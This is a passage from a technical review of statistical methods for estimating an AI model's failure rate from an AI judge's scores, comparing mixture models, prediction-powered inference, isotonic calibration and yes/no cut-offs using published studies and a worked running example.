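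Chan, Fornace and colleagues (2021), in *Determining seropositivity*, reviewed 55 articles on multi-disease antibody surveys and found 14 that used mixtures. They warn that mixtures may not be suitable where transmission is very low or very high, because one of the two groups may be almost absent. In *Investigation of Mixture Modelling Algorithms as a Tool*, a 2005 survey of children for a parasitic worm disease gave a prevalence of 6.4% at the original cut-off, 9.0% at a cut-off from a two-component mixture, and 17.3% when everyone in the mixture's uncertain range was counted as positive.

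### Several kinds of failure

A judge's scores may come from more than two groups. Some failures may be blatant and others subtle, and non-failures may include both ordinary answers and harmless answers about alarming subjects. Adding components improves the model's fit but doesn't show which components contain failures.

Sepúlveda and colleagues fitted mixture models to malaria antibody readings from 6,400 people on Bioko Island in Equatorial Guinea. A two-component mixture classified 56.1% of them as positive. A three-component mixture fitted better, and classified 66.8% as positive when they counted the middle group as exposed to malaria. But the middle group could also be unexposed people with naturally higher antibody levels, and the readings alone were not enough to tell which. Léon and colleagues had the same problem with an earlier five-component model, because they had to decide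 afterwards which components were infections.

Bouman and colleagues simulated labelled data that leave out one group completely. 20% of infections were asymptomatic and had lower antibody levels, but the case sera came only from severe infections. The ordinary mixture underestimated the infection rate. When they added a third component with an unknown share and an unknown mean, the estimated total infection rate was right on average. They recommend always fitting such a component and using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether it improves the fit, which is not possible with yes/no verdicts.

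This test favoured the method, however, because readings for severe infections and controls did not overlap and the third component had the correct gamma shape. The separate estimates for severe and asymptomatic infections also depended strongly on how much their readings differed. Similarly, if 4% of a model's outputs are blatant failures and another 1% are subtle failures that score exactly like non-failures, any mixture fitted to the scores will detect only the 4%.

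### Classifier and AI-judge scores

There seems to be no published study that estimates a model's failure rate by fitting a mixture to an AI judge's continuous scores. The closest work either estimates something else or uses yes/no verdicts. For example, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates failure rates by maximum likelihood, but from verdicts.

Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fit a mixture to the continuous scores of several classifiers at once to estimate each classifier's accuracy, calibration and area under the ROC curve. They don't assume a fixed shape for the mixture's curves, and they start EM by assigning each unlabelled example a class at random, with probabilities given by the classifiers' average score. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, their accuracy estimates were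 off by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five tasks, compared with 3.4 for the best competing method.

One task was to predict which emergency patients would return within three days, which about 3% did. The classifiers were poor, and their accuracy was essentially the share of patients who did not return, so the error in estimated accuracy is close to the error in the estimated rate of return. With 20 labels, the error in estimated accuracy was 0.45 points for the joint mixture, 1.6 for the same method using one classifier at a time, and 5.1 for the labels alone. An older method, which fits truncated normal curves to one classifier's scores, was off by 14.7 points with 20 labels and 11.7 with 100, compared with 1.4 for 100 labels alone.

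The good results probably depend partly on the starting point. The classifiers were trained on data similar to the test data, so their average probability was already close to the true rate. An AI judge's average stated probability may be much further from it.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, study AI judges directly. They asked each of seven open-weight models ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference answer, then fitted a mixture to the number of yes votes, a coarse judge score from 0 to 10. They used 250 items and three versions of the prompt, and compared the estimates with human labels.

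The simplest mixture model assumes that the ten votes are independent given the true label, but they were highly correlated. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten votes carried only as much information as one or two independent votes. Most counts were near 0 or 10, so the model estimated that the judges rarely made mistakes. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value from the human labels.

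Zhang and Martinez replaced each binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, which lets items of the same class differ in how likely the judge is to accept them. The beta-binomial model generally requires at least five votes per item to be identifiable, compared with three for the binomial model. Its intervals for the share of correct answers contained the true value in about 90% of settings.

The accuracy of these unlabelled estimates depended heavily on J:

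| J | Average error in the estimated share (points) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 33.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Above 0.8 | 2.7 |

The true shares were 24% and 49%, so even the best of these errors would be large for a failure rate of 5%.

Adding labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the settings where J was positive. But Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers among them nearly matched the share in the whole sample, and they acknowledge that this exaggerates the benefit. In a separate simulation where the labelled items were chosen at random, the mixture model's estimate was approximately unbiased and had a smaller error than prediction-powered inference, which uses labels on randomly chosen items to correct the judge's average. Zhang and Martinez still recommend prediction-powered inference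 or a similar method when such labels are available and only the overall rate matters, because these methods need weaker assumptions about the judge's errors.

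## Turning scores into probabilities and averaging them

Cut-offs and mixture models both start from how scores are distributed among failures and non-failures. Regression estimators work in the other direction and predict the human label from the score. The evaluator picks m of the N target outputs at random, has people label them, and then takes three steps:

1. Use the labelled outputs to fit a curve g(s) that estimates the calibrated probability η(s).
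2. Average g(S) over all N outputs.
3. Add the average of Y − g(S) over the m labelled outputs, where Y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The difference Y − g(S) is called the residual. Prediction-powered inference, which Zhang and Martinez recommend, is the simplest version. It uses the judge's own verdict or probability as g, so no fitting is needed.

### Why the judge's own probabilities are not enough

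The average of η over the target outputs is q, so we can estimate q by asking the judge for probabilities and averaging them, but only if those probabilities are right, on average, for these outputs. If the judge in the running example gives probabilities suited to a 20% failure rate, their average is again 12.6% instead of 5%, with a standard error of only 0.2 points. Scoring more outputs would reduce the standard error but not the bias.

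Landesberg and Narayan averaged raw judge scores and computed ordinary 95% intervals, and none of the intervals in 50 repetitions contained the true value. The raw scores still put pairs of AI systems in the right order 91% of the time, so a judge can rank systems well even when its average scores are far from the true values.

Uncorrected probabilities are not reliably better than verdicts. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models give category probabilities for news sentences, online comments and protest reports. They estimated how the categories varied between sources, regions or years, using either the probabilities or each text's most likely category. The probabilities gave the smaller error in five of nine comparisons without human labels, and in all nine after correction with human labels.

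### What the residual term does

The corrected estimate is unbiased for any g that the evaluator fixes in advance. The labelled outputs are a random sample of the target outputs, so g(S) has the same expected average in both. These expected averages cancel, leaving the expected value of Y, which is q. In the example above, the average residual is about −7.6 points, so the corrected estimate is 12.6 − 7.6 = 5%. If g is zero everywhere, the estimate is the share of labelled outputs that failed.

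The choice of g does affect the variance, which for a fixed g is

variance = q(1 − q)/N + (1/m − 1/N) · Var(Y − g(S))

In the running example with N = 10,000 and m = 500, the labelled share alone has a standard error of 0.97 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.81 points with g = η and 0.92 points with the miscalibrated probabilities. A miscalibrated g makes the corrected estimate somewhat less precise, but the estimate still averages 5%.

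A worse g can make the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone. For example, if g is the raw verdict at the highest-J cut-off of 1, the standard error is 1.64 points. The verdict flags 16% of non-failures, and each of these has a residual of −1, which makes the residuals much noisier than the labels.

PPI++, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, fixes this by multiplying g by a constant λ chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the labelled share. For the verdict at a cut-off of 1, tuning reduces the standard error from 1.64 to 0.91 points.

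### Fitting the curve with isotonic regression

A constant can only stretch or shrink the scores, so evaluators often use isotonic regression to learn the shape of η as well. It finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error on the labels, and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of failure. The fitted curve is a step function, and the data determine where the steps are.

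Here is a small example with ten labelled outputs, sorted by score.

| Score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted η | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm moves from left to right and merges neighbours whenever a value drops. The failure at 1.1 comes before a non-failure at 1.4, so the two merge into a step of 1/2. The next label is 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins them and lowers the step to 1/3. The failure at 1.9 and the non-failure at 2.2 also merge into a step of 1/2. A target output that scores 1.5 gets a failure probability of 1/3. One that scores 6 gets 1, because the curve is flat beyond the last label.

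The fitted values average 0.4, which is also the share of failures among the ten labels. Isotonic regression always preserves this average, so the residuals on the labels used for the fit add up to zero. The correction in step 3 therefore does nothing, even though the curve has clearly fit some noise. For example, it predicts that every output above 2.6 fails, based on two labels.

In cross-fitting, the evaluator splits the labels into groups and computes each group's residuals from a curve fitted to the other groups, so that the residual term can correct the average of the curve. Suppose one group contains every second output in the table, starting with the one scored 0.3, and the other group contains the rest. If each score takes the value of the nearest labelled score below it, the first group's curve misses the failure at 1.1 and wrongly gives the non-failure at 2.2 a probability of 1.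 The second group's curve is too low for the failures at 1.9 and 2.6. The held-out residuals average +0.1, so the evaluator would add ten percentage points to the average of the curve. With ten labels, this correction is mostly noise, which the in-sample residuals had hidden. Lee and Kim (2026) also warn in *MEC* that reusing labels distorts the coverage of intervals, and they combine cross-fitting with weights that make the labelled sample resemble the target.

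In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) prove that isotonic regression gives the smallest variance of any non-decreasing transformation of the score in large samples. A yes/no verdict is one such transformation, because it changes from 0 to 1 at a cut-off. In large samples, the isotonic estimate is therefore at least as precise as the estimate from the best cut-off. They also show that fitting a straight line to the scores is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. These results don't establish how many labels are needed for a sample to count as large.

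### The best precision that random labels allow

Chen and colleagues work out the smallest variance that any well-behaved large-sample estimator can reach from N judge scores and m random labels:

variance = Var[η(S)]/N + E[Var(Y | S)]/m

The labels vary for two reasons. Outputs have different scores, and the score explains this part of the variance, Var[η(S)]. Outputs with the same score can also have different labels, which contributes E[Var(Y | S)], the average of η(1 − η). The two parts add up to the total variance of the labels, q(1 − q). All N outputs help average out the first part, but only the m labelled outputs help average out the second.

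The table shows how much of the label variance each form of the score explains in the running example, and the standard error it gives with 10,000 outputs, 500 of them labelled.

| What the evaluator keeps | Share of label variance explained | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labels only) | 0% | 0.97 | 500 |
| Verdict at t = 1 (highest J) | 14% | 0.91 | 580 |
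| Verdict at t = 2 (best cut-off) | 24% | 0.85 | 650 |
| Full score | 33% | 0.81 | 725 |

Even with infinitely many scored outputs, a judge that explains 33% of the label variance can replace at most a third of the labels. The standard error would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80 points. When f1 and f0 were known exactly, the same 10,000 scores gave about as much information as 3,260 labels. Here the evaluator has to learn the link between score and label from 500 labels, which causes nearly all of the uncertainty.

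The limit applies to labels drawn with equal probability. The residual term also works if the evaluator is more likely to label some outputs than others and divides each residual by that output's chance of selection. The best sampling probability is proportional to √(η(1 − η)), which concentrates labels on outputs whose score leaves the most doubt. In the running example, this reduces the standard error from 0.81 to 0.60 points, about what 1,300 random labels would give. It requires a rough estimate of η before labelling starts, and a failure among the low scores will get a very large weight. Still, in this example the score helps more in choosing what to label than in predicting the labels.

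### Verdicts, ratings and straight lines

With a yes/no verdict, η has only two values, one for flagged outputs and one for the rest, so a straight line can fit it exactly. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that PPI++ and maximum likelihood both reach the smallest possible variance for verdicts. Untuned prediction-powered inference has a larger variance, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has a larger one still. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from untuned prediction-powered inference. For the weakest judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

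A rating or a continuous score can have a curved η, which a straight line fits badly. To test this, Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rates outputs 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The true quality was a continuous number, normally distributed around 1 for outputs rated 1, around 2 for those rated 2, and around a value between 3 and 9 for those rated 3. The design comes from *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2025), which proposes a flexible fit.

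When the averages for the three ratings were 1, 2 and 3, the rating was already on the right scale and all the corrected methods gave equally wide intervals. As the top average rose, they all kept the right coverage, but some intervals became wider than others. Untuned prediction-powered inference gave the widest, followed by PPI++ and a straight-line fit. The more flexible fits, a separate average for each rating or a smooth curve, gave the narrowest. With averages of 1, 2 and 9 and a tenth of the outputs labelled, the variance formula makes the straight-line interval about 1.3 times as wide as a flexible fit's and the untuned interval about twice as wide.

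This judge never confuses the three groups, so the simulation probably makes the flexible fit look better than it is. But η is often curved for failures too. The raw score explains only 16% of the label variance in the running example, so an evaluator who keeps the score but adjusts it only with PPI++ would get a less precise estimate than one who turns it into yes/no verdicts at a well-chosen cutoff.

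Wang and Li's results also suggest that rescaling accounts for much of the difference between scores and verdicts. When they used the model's output directly as g, keeping the probabilities instead of only the most likely category reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. When they first fitted g to human labels, the reduction was only 0.6% to 4.1%, because fitting already corrects the overconfidence of a 0 or 1. However, they were estimating a set of regression coefficients, not a single rate.

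The judge also has to be informative. Chen and colleagues applied the methods to human votes between pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and used a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, maximum likelihood and their efficient estimator, 35 to 44 for the untuned version of PPI++, and 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The usual formula applied to the 41 to 49 labels alone would give narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts explain at most about a fifth of the label variance, and the error from estimating the adjustment with so few labels seems to have cancelled the gain.

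### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan built a complete procedure, Causal Judge Evaluation, around isotonic regression. They had five AI systems answer each of 4,961 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every answer. Scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, replaced human labels. Two models from the same company may agree more than a model and a person would, so the reported precision could be optimistic for human labels.

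The estimate is the average of the isotonic curve over all answers plus the cross-fitted average residual. A two-stage version first fits a smooth curve that can also use other facts, such as the length of the answer, and then applies isotonic regression to the ranks from that curve. Including length allows for judges that favour long answers. It raised the share of correctly ordered pairs of systems from 91.8% to 94.4%, but it also raised the typical error in the level from 2.2 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The level matters more for a failure rate, so the simpler version may be better.

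Most of the difficulty was in the confidence intervals. The usual formula treats the fitted curve as exact. With 1,000 answers, 50 of them (5%) labelled, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the total variance, so leaving it out shrinks the interval to about a third of the right width. In the running example, also with 5% labelled, 98% of the variance comes from the labels.

Landesberg and Narayan compared several ways of computing 95% intervals at labelled shares of 5% and 25%:

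| Method | Share of intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores, no calibration | 0% |
| Isotonic curve treated as exact | 15–52% |
| Jackknife: refit the curve with one group of labels left out at a time | 70–89% |
| Bootstrap with the residual term | 93–99% |

The bootstrap draws prompts at random with replacement, refits the curve on the labels drawn, recalculates the whole estimate, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the results includes the uncertainty about the curve. The jackknife also accounts for this uncertainty, but its intervals are centred on an average that omits the residual term and has some bias. Calibration reduced the typical error by 72%, from 8.3 to 2.3 points, excluding one system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers, for which the calibration failed.

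Since the labels dominate the variance, Landesberg and Narayan advise buying more labels when the curve accounts for more than half of it, and scoring more outputs when it accounts for less than a fifth. They also derive a square-root rule for splitting a budget. In the notation used here, the variance is smallest for a given budget when

m/N = √( E[Var(Y | S)] / Var[η(S)] × cost of a score / cost of a label )

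In the running example, the ratio of variances is about 2. If a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge score, the evaluator should label about 4.5% of the outputs. If it costs 16 times as much, they should label 36%.

### How many labels the fit needs

The formulas above assume there are enough labels to learn the curve. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) measures how the quality of calibrated probabilities depends on the number of labels when many judges vote on which of two answers is better. Li combined the votes of 38 to 174 judges into one probability and adjusted it with a smooth three-parameter curve fitted to labelled pairs. The error dropped sharply at about 30 labels. On one benchmark, all 104 judges reached a given error with 75 labels, while the five most accurate judges needed more than 300. A weak judge can help because its disagreements mark difficult cases, and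 a consistently wrong judge can help if the fit reverses its votes.

These numbers are a poor guide for failure rates. Li measured log-loss, which penalises wrong probabilities on individual pairs, and did not measure the error of an overall rate. The log-losses are also surprisingly low. On another benchmark, the full panel picked the better answer 74% of the time before calibration. After calibration, its log-loss was 0.016, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. Rescaling a single number can hardly achieve that unless almost all the labels were the same, in which case the curve would only have to learn the common value. The sharp drop at 30 labels is specific to this curve, because simpler curves with one or two parameters did not show it.

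Rare failures make the calibration curve harder to fit. At a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 75 labels contains about four failures, and most of the steps in an isotonic curve fitted to this sample would depend on the scores those four happened to receive. A curve with one or two parameters is safer with so few labels, and the evaluator can switch to isotonic regression as more labels come in.

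*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) found the same trade-off when combining up to seven judges. It compared estimating a separate probability for every combination of judge outputs with combining the judges through a few weights. The weighted method had lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and clearly lower error in 11. Estimating separate probabilities did much better only on artificial data in which the label depended on six judges jointly, and only when there were enough labels to cover the combinations of outputs.

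With very few labels, accepting some bias may even give a more accurate estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses maximum likelihood on verdicts, but constrains the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate to 75% intervals computed from the labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence recovers some of the information that the verdicts discard. Fitting each group separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best competitor, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

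More labels do not help if the score is only weakly related to the outcome. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers' ratings and used isotonic regression to correct the judges' scale. The correction removed almost all of the average bias, but the corrected estimates varied as much as estimates from the human ratings alone, and their intervals were wider at every number of labels tested. Predicting the average human label for every item, without using a judge, removed the bias about as well.

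The same study shows why the curve has to predict the quantity the evaluator wants to report. It counted workers' ratings of 7 or more as acceptable. Isotonic regression fitted to the ratings pulls the predictions towards the middle. As a result, counting how many predictions reached 7 gave an acceptance share that was typically wrong by 10.7 points. Fitting the curve to whether each rating reached 7, and averaging the resulting probabilities, reduced the error to 0.1 points or less.

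## How much precision a verdict loses

Turning a judge's score into a verdict can't make the estimated failure rate more precise, and by Tasche's argument it usually makes the estimate less precise. The size of the loss is harder to establish. Only one published experiment with an AI judge seems to compare corrected verdicts directly with calibrated scores, and the gap was very large.

### The Causal Judge Evaluation experiment

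Landesberg and Narayan used 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. People had chosen the better answer in each pair, and answer A won 50.5% of the time. They aimed to estimate this win rate in place of a failure rate. GPT-4o-mini scored each pair. The experiment covered three policies (verbose, terse and contrarian), and the judge's J averaged 0.41 across them. They chose preference data as the most favourable test for verdicts, because J was only 0.05 when the judge assessed whether code was correct.

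Both methods used the same number of labels, the same test data and the same random seeds. The first fitted a curve to predict the human choice from the judge's score, then averaged the predicted probabilities. The second turned each score into a yes/no verdict at each of five cut-offs (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7) and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, with the confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend. Errors and half-widths in the table are in percentage points.

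| Method | Typical error | Half-width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores | 0.4 | 1.5 | 96.4% |
| Rogan–Gladen, cut-off 0.5 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 95.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen, cut-off 0.6 (best) | 6.1 | 13.6 | 98.9% |

Landesberg and Narayan give two reasons for the gap. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, which magnifies every error, and a verdict discards part of the judge's signal. Only the second loss comes from converting scores to verdicts. The experiment switched from scores to verdicts and from regression to the Rogan–Gladen correction at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Trying five cut-offs rules out a badly placed cut-off as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the two effects, because every verdict went through the same correction.

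The gap also looks too large for the two changes together. If 0.41 is J at the judge's best cut-off and the labels were a random sample, a Rogan–Gladen half-width of 13.6 points implies about 260 labels. When half the outcomes are wins, J at the best cut-off equals the average of |2η − 1|, and the share of label variance that the score explains equals the average of (2η − 1)². The second average can't exceed the first, because |2η − 1| is never above 1, so this judge's score explains at most 41% of the variance. With 260 labels, the half-width for calibrated scores would be at least 4.7 points, about a third of the Rogan–Gladen figure. A half-width of 1.5 points would take about 3,000 labels.

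One policy with a J close to zero could widen the average Rogan–Gladen interval enough to explain the difference, but Landesberg and Narayan don't report J for each policy. They also don't give the number of labels or define the true rate in the main text or the appendices. In their main benchmark, they subtract the sampling noise in the true rate from the measured error. If they did the same here, the 0.4 would be too low. That could also explain why intervals with a half-width almost four times the typical error still missed the true rate 3.6% of the time.

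Landesberg and Narayan got a more plausible result in a follow-up test, where they varied the share of wins among the labels. When that share matched the share in the target set, the typical error was 0.9 points for calibrated scores and 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. That ratio of about 3.6 is equivalent to a 13-fold difference in sample size, which is also the figure Landesberg and Narayan give when they summarise the advantage of calibrated scores. Intervals nine times narrower would imply a factor of about 80.

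### Separating the cut from the estimator

In the running example we can change one thing at a time. The evaluator has 10,000 outputs, 5% of them failures, and labels 500 at random, of which about 25 are failures. Let R² be the share of label variance explained by whatever the evaluator keeps, which is φ² for a verdict and 0.33 for the full score. In large samples, with m labels and N outputs,

regression variance = q(1 − q) · [(1 − R²)/m + R²/N]

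inversion variance = q(1 − q) · [(1 − R²)/m + 1/N] / R²

The standard errors of both estimators fall as R² rises, so with random labels, the best cut-off for both is the one with the highest φ, which is about 2. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 0.97 points.

| Estimator | Verdict at highest J (t = 1) | Verdict at best cut-off (t = 2) | Full score |
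|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 2.46 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| Regression | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The equivalent of the Causal Judge Evaluation comparison is between inversion on verdicts, with a standard error of 1.77, and regression on full scores, with a standard error of 0.81. Most of that gap comes from the estimator, because regression on verdicts lowers the standard error to 0.85. Inversion on full scores gives 1.45, which is worse than ignoring the judge.

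Inversion does badly here because it ignores how many of the labelled outputs failed. It uses the labels only to estimate how scores are distributed within each class, so it would treat 25 failures found by chance the same as 25 collected on purpose. But 25 failures in 500 random labels already give an estimate of 5%. In large samples, the regression estimate is equivalent to a weighted average of this labelled share and the inversion estimate. The labelled share has a standard error of 0.97 percentage points, and the inversion estimate has one of 1.77 at the best cut-off. The best weights are therefore 77% and 23%, which give the average a standard error of 0.85 points.

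These results assume that the labels come from the target outputs. If they come from an earlier model's outputs, the labelled share estimates the wrong rate, and inversion may be the only usable method.

When the target set is large, the standard error from inversion is 1/√R² times the one from regression, so inversion loses the most precision relative to regression when the judge is weak. Under regression, the loss from cutting scores into verdicts is limited, because in large samples an estimate that uses a tuned verdict is never less precise than one from the labels alone. In this example, a cut can raise the standard error by at most about 20%, from 0.81 to 0.97. The best cut-off raises it by about 5%, which about 60 extra labels would offset.

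Existing measurements roughly match the table. In Tasche's 2019 simulations, which all used inversion, keeping the score instead of the best verdict narrowed the intervals by about 15%, compared with 18% here. In Wang and Li's comparison, keeping the probabilities after fitting them to human labels reduced the error by at most 4.1%, compared with about 5% here.

The balance changes when the judge is very good. The next table repeats the calculation with the failures' average score at 4 instead of 2, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.998 and a best cut-off of about 2.7.

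| Estimator | Verdict at highest J (t = 2) | Verdict at best cut-off (t = 2.7) | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Regression | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

With an excellent judge, using the less precise estimator and reducing the score to a yes/no verdict each add roughly 10% to the standard error at the best cut-off. A poorly chosen cut-off adds more. With regression, the verdict at the highest-J cut-off has a standard error about 45% larger than the full score's, because about 31% of its flags are false alarms, compared with about 7% at the best cut-off. An evaluator with an excellent judge therefore has more to gain from placing the cut-off well, or from keeping the score, than one with an average judge.

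Both tables are large-sample approximations, but the labelled sample contains only 25 failures. The full-score column assumes the evaluator knows the shape of η, though a curve fitted to 25 failures would be noisy. The verdict columns assume the evaluator knows the best cut-off. At t = 2.7, the strong judge would produce only one or two false positives among the 475 labelled non-failures, so the estimated false-positive rate would often be badly wrong.

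### The same verdicts with different estimators

Chen and colleagues' test on human votes from Chatbot Arena measures, on real data, how much precision the estimator alone loses. The votes compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and Opus 4's true win rates were between 45% and 52%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 each gave a verdict on every pair of answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the random split of the votes into labels and a target set 1,000 times for each judge and rival.

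The Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as those of the efficient estimators, such as PPI++. Every method used the same verdicts, so cutting scores into verdicts caused none of this difference. The 90% Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true rate in every split, so they were wider than they needed to be. The efficient estimators' intervals contained it close to the intended 90% of the time. Intervals around the raw share of verdicts almost always contained the true rate in one case and never did in others, depending on whether the judge's errors canceled.

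The ratio of three probably understates the loss of precision for the weakest judges. The formulas above predict a ratio of about 2 for the best judge, with a J of 0.46, and about 7 for the weakest, with a J of 0.14. A Rogan–Gladen interval seven times as wide as the 27 to 30 points of the efficient estimators would be wider than the 100-point scale. These values of J are rough, because each comes from fewer than 50 labels.

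Fiedler attributes the growth of the variance with 1/J² to the Rogan–Gladen formula rather than to the estimation problem, and notes that PPI++ loses precision more gradually as the judge gets worse. He still advises caution with any corrected estimate when J is low, and it is often wrong to just switch estimators and continue.

### When the judge has little to add

In the running example, the full score explains a third of the label variance, but a real judge's scores can explain far less. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* tested 33 judge configurations, built on six model families, against 4,501 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers experienced in the relevant occupation had rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. After isotonic regression, the best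 judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings.

A linear correction based on the judge's score can reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by at most 1 − √(1 − R²), which is 4.3% when R² is 0.085. Converting the score to a yes/no verdict can't lose much more precision than this, because it can lose at most the precision that the score added.

Even the 4.3% was hard to obtain in practice. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* simulated evaluations with 5% to 50% of the ratings as labels:

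- With the raw scores and a tuned weight, the standard deviation was 0.96 to 1.02 times that of the human ratings alone.
- With an isotonic curve fitted to the labels, it was 0.96 to 1.08 times as large, with a median of 1.00.
- With the raw scores at full weight, it was up to 1.8 times as large.

The intervals from the fitted scores were 2% to 12% wider than those from the human ratings alone, depending on the judge and the number of labels. Part of the extra width comes from an approximate allowance for noise in the fitted curve, so the intervals may be slightly wider than necessary. A simple predictor based on word frequencies did about as well as the judges.

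Only one worker rated each response, so some of the unexplained variance is probably disagreement between workers. A judge may explain more of the variance when failures are clear-cut, such as working instructions for a weapon. Still, a judge that ranks responses better than chance, as all 33 did, can add almost nothing to the precision of an estimated failure rate.

### Cutting after calibration

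Converting a calibrated rating to a yes/no verdict also biases the estimate, as noted in the previous section, and more data won't remove the bias. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in the estimated acceptance share for 32 of the configurations in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*.

| Method | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, cut at 7 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Score shifted to match the workers' average, cut at 7 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
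| Isotonic fit to the ratings, cut at 7 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic fit to acceptance, probabilities averaged | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Constant, with no judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The third row fails because a predicted average rating is not a chance of acceptance. Suppose the judge can't tell 100 responses apart, and workers give them an average rating of 6.8, with 58 of them rated 7 or higher. A good calibration predicts 6.8 for every response, so counting the predictions of 7 or higher gives an acceptance share of 0%. Averaging the calibrated probabilities of acceptance gives 58%. The weaker the judge, the more the predictions cluster around the overall average, and the more the result depends on whether that average is above or below the cut-off. Adding the average residual from labelled responses would correct this bias, as it does for any other verdict.

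The last row shows that the near-zero errors above it prove little about the judges. The constant comes from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the ratings into five groups and predicts each group's acceptance share to be the share in the other four. If the groups are the same size, each group's share appears in four of the five predictions with a weight of a quarter, so the predictions average exactly to the overall share and the error is zero. Isotonic regression preserves the average of the labels it is fitted to, so its error is also close to zero whether or not the judge is informative.

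This test therefore detects bias but not a lack of information. It also uses about 3,600 labels for each prediction, enough to estimate the overall share without a judge. A judge could help only when labels are scarce, and the simulations with 5% to 50% of the labels found little or no benefit.

### An experiment to measure the loss

No published experiment with AI judges seems to vary the estimator and the cut separately. A suitable one would start with a large set of outputs that people have fully labelled, so that the true failure rate is known. Failures should be rare, and the judge's continuous scores should be available. The researchers would draw 500 labels at random, hide the rest, and compute the six estimates in the first standard-error table along with the labelled share. They would choose the cut-off and fit the curve using only those 500 labels, so that each method's error includes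 the noise from the step it depends on.

Repeating the draw 10,000 times would take only computing time and would measure each standard error to within about 1%, enough to detect the 5% loss from a good cut-off in the running example.

Some of the data for this experiment already exist. The full collection behind *Right Order, Wrong Scale* has 45,796 ratings, and two judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, have scored every response. Workers found about 39% of the responses unacceptable. Randomly discarding most of these would leave about 29,000 responses with a failure rate of 5%. But these judges are weak, so turning their scores into yes/no verdicts would probably lose little precision. The experiment would also need a dataset on which the judge explains most of the label variance, because there the choice of cut-off could matter more than the choice of estimator.

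## What the scores of AI judges look like

In the running example, the judge's scores are normally distributed, so keeping the score instead of only the yes/no verdict always adds some precision. Real judges often give most outputs one of a few scores. How tightly the scores bunch depends on the judge and on how the evaluator gets a score from it.

### Getting a number from a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it knows. If the judge has to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an output failed, the evaluator can use the probabilities instead of the word:

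score = P("yes" tokens) / [P("yes" tokens) + P("no" tokens)]

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, use this formula for three open models that check mathematical answers. In their setup "yes" means correct, so the failure score is one minus the result. Several tokens count as "no" because versions with different capitals or spaces are separate tokens. Matching only the first letters picks up 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". But switching to exact matching changed the area under the ROC curve by at most 0.001.

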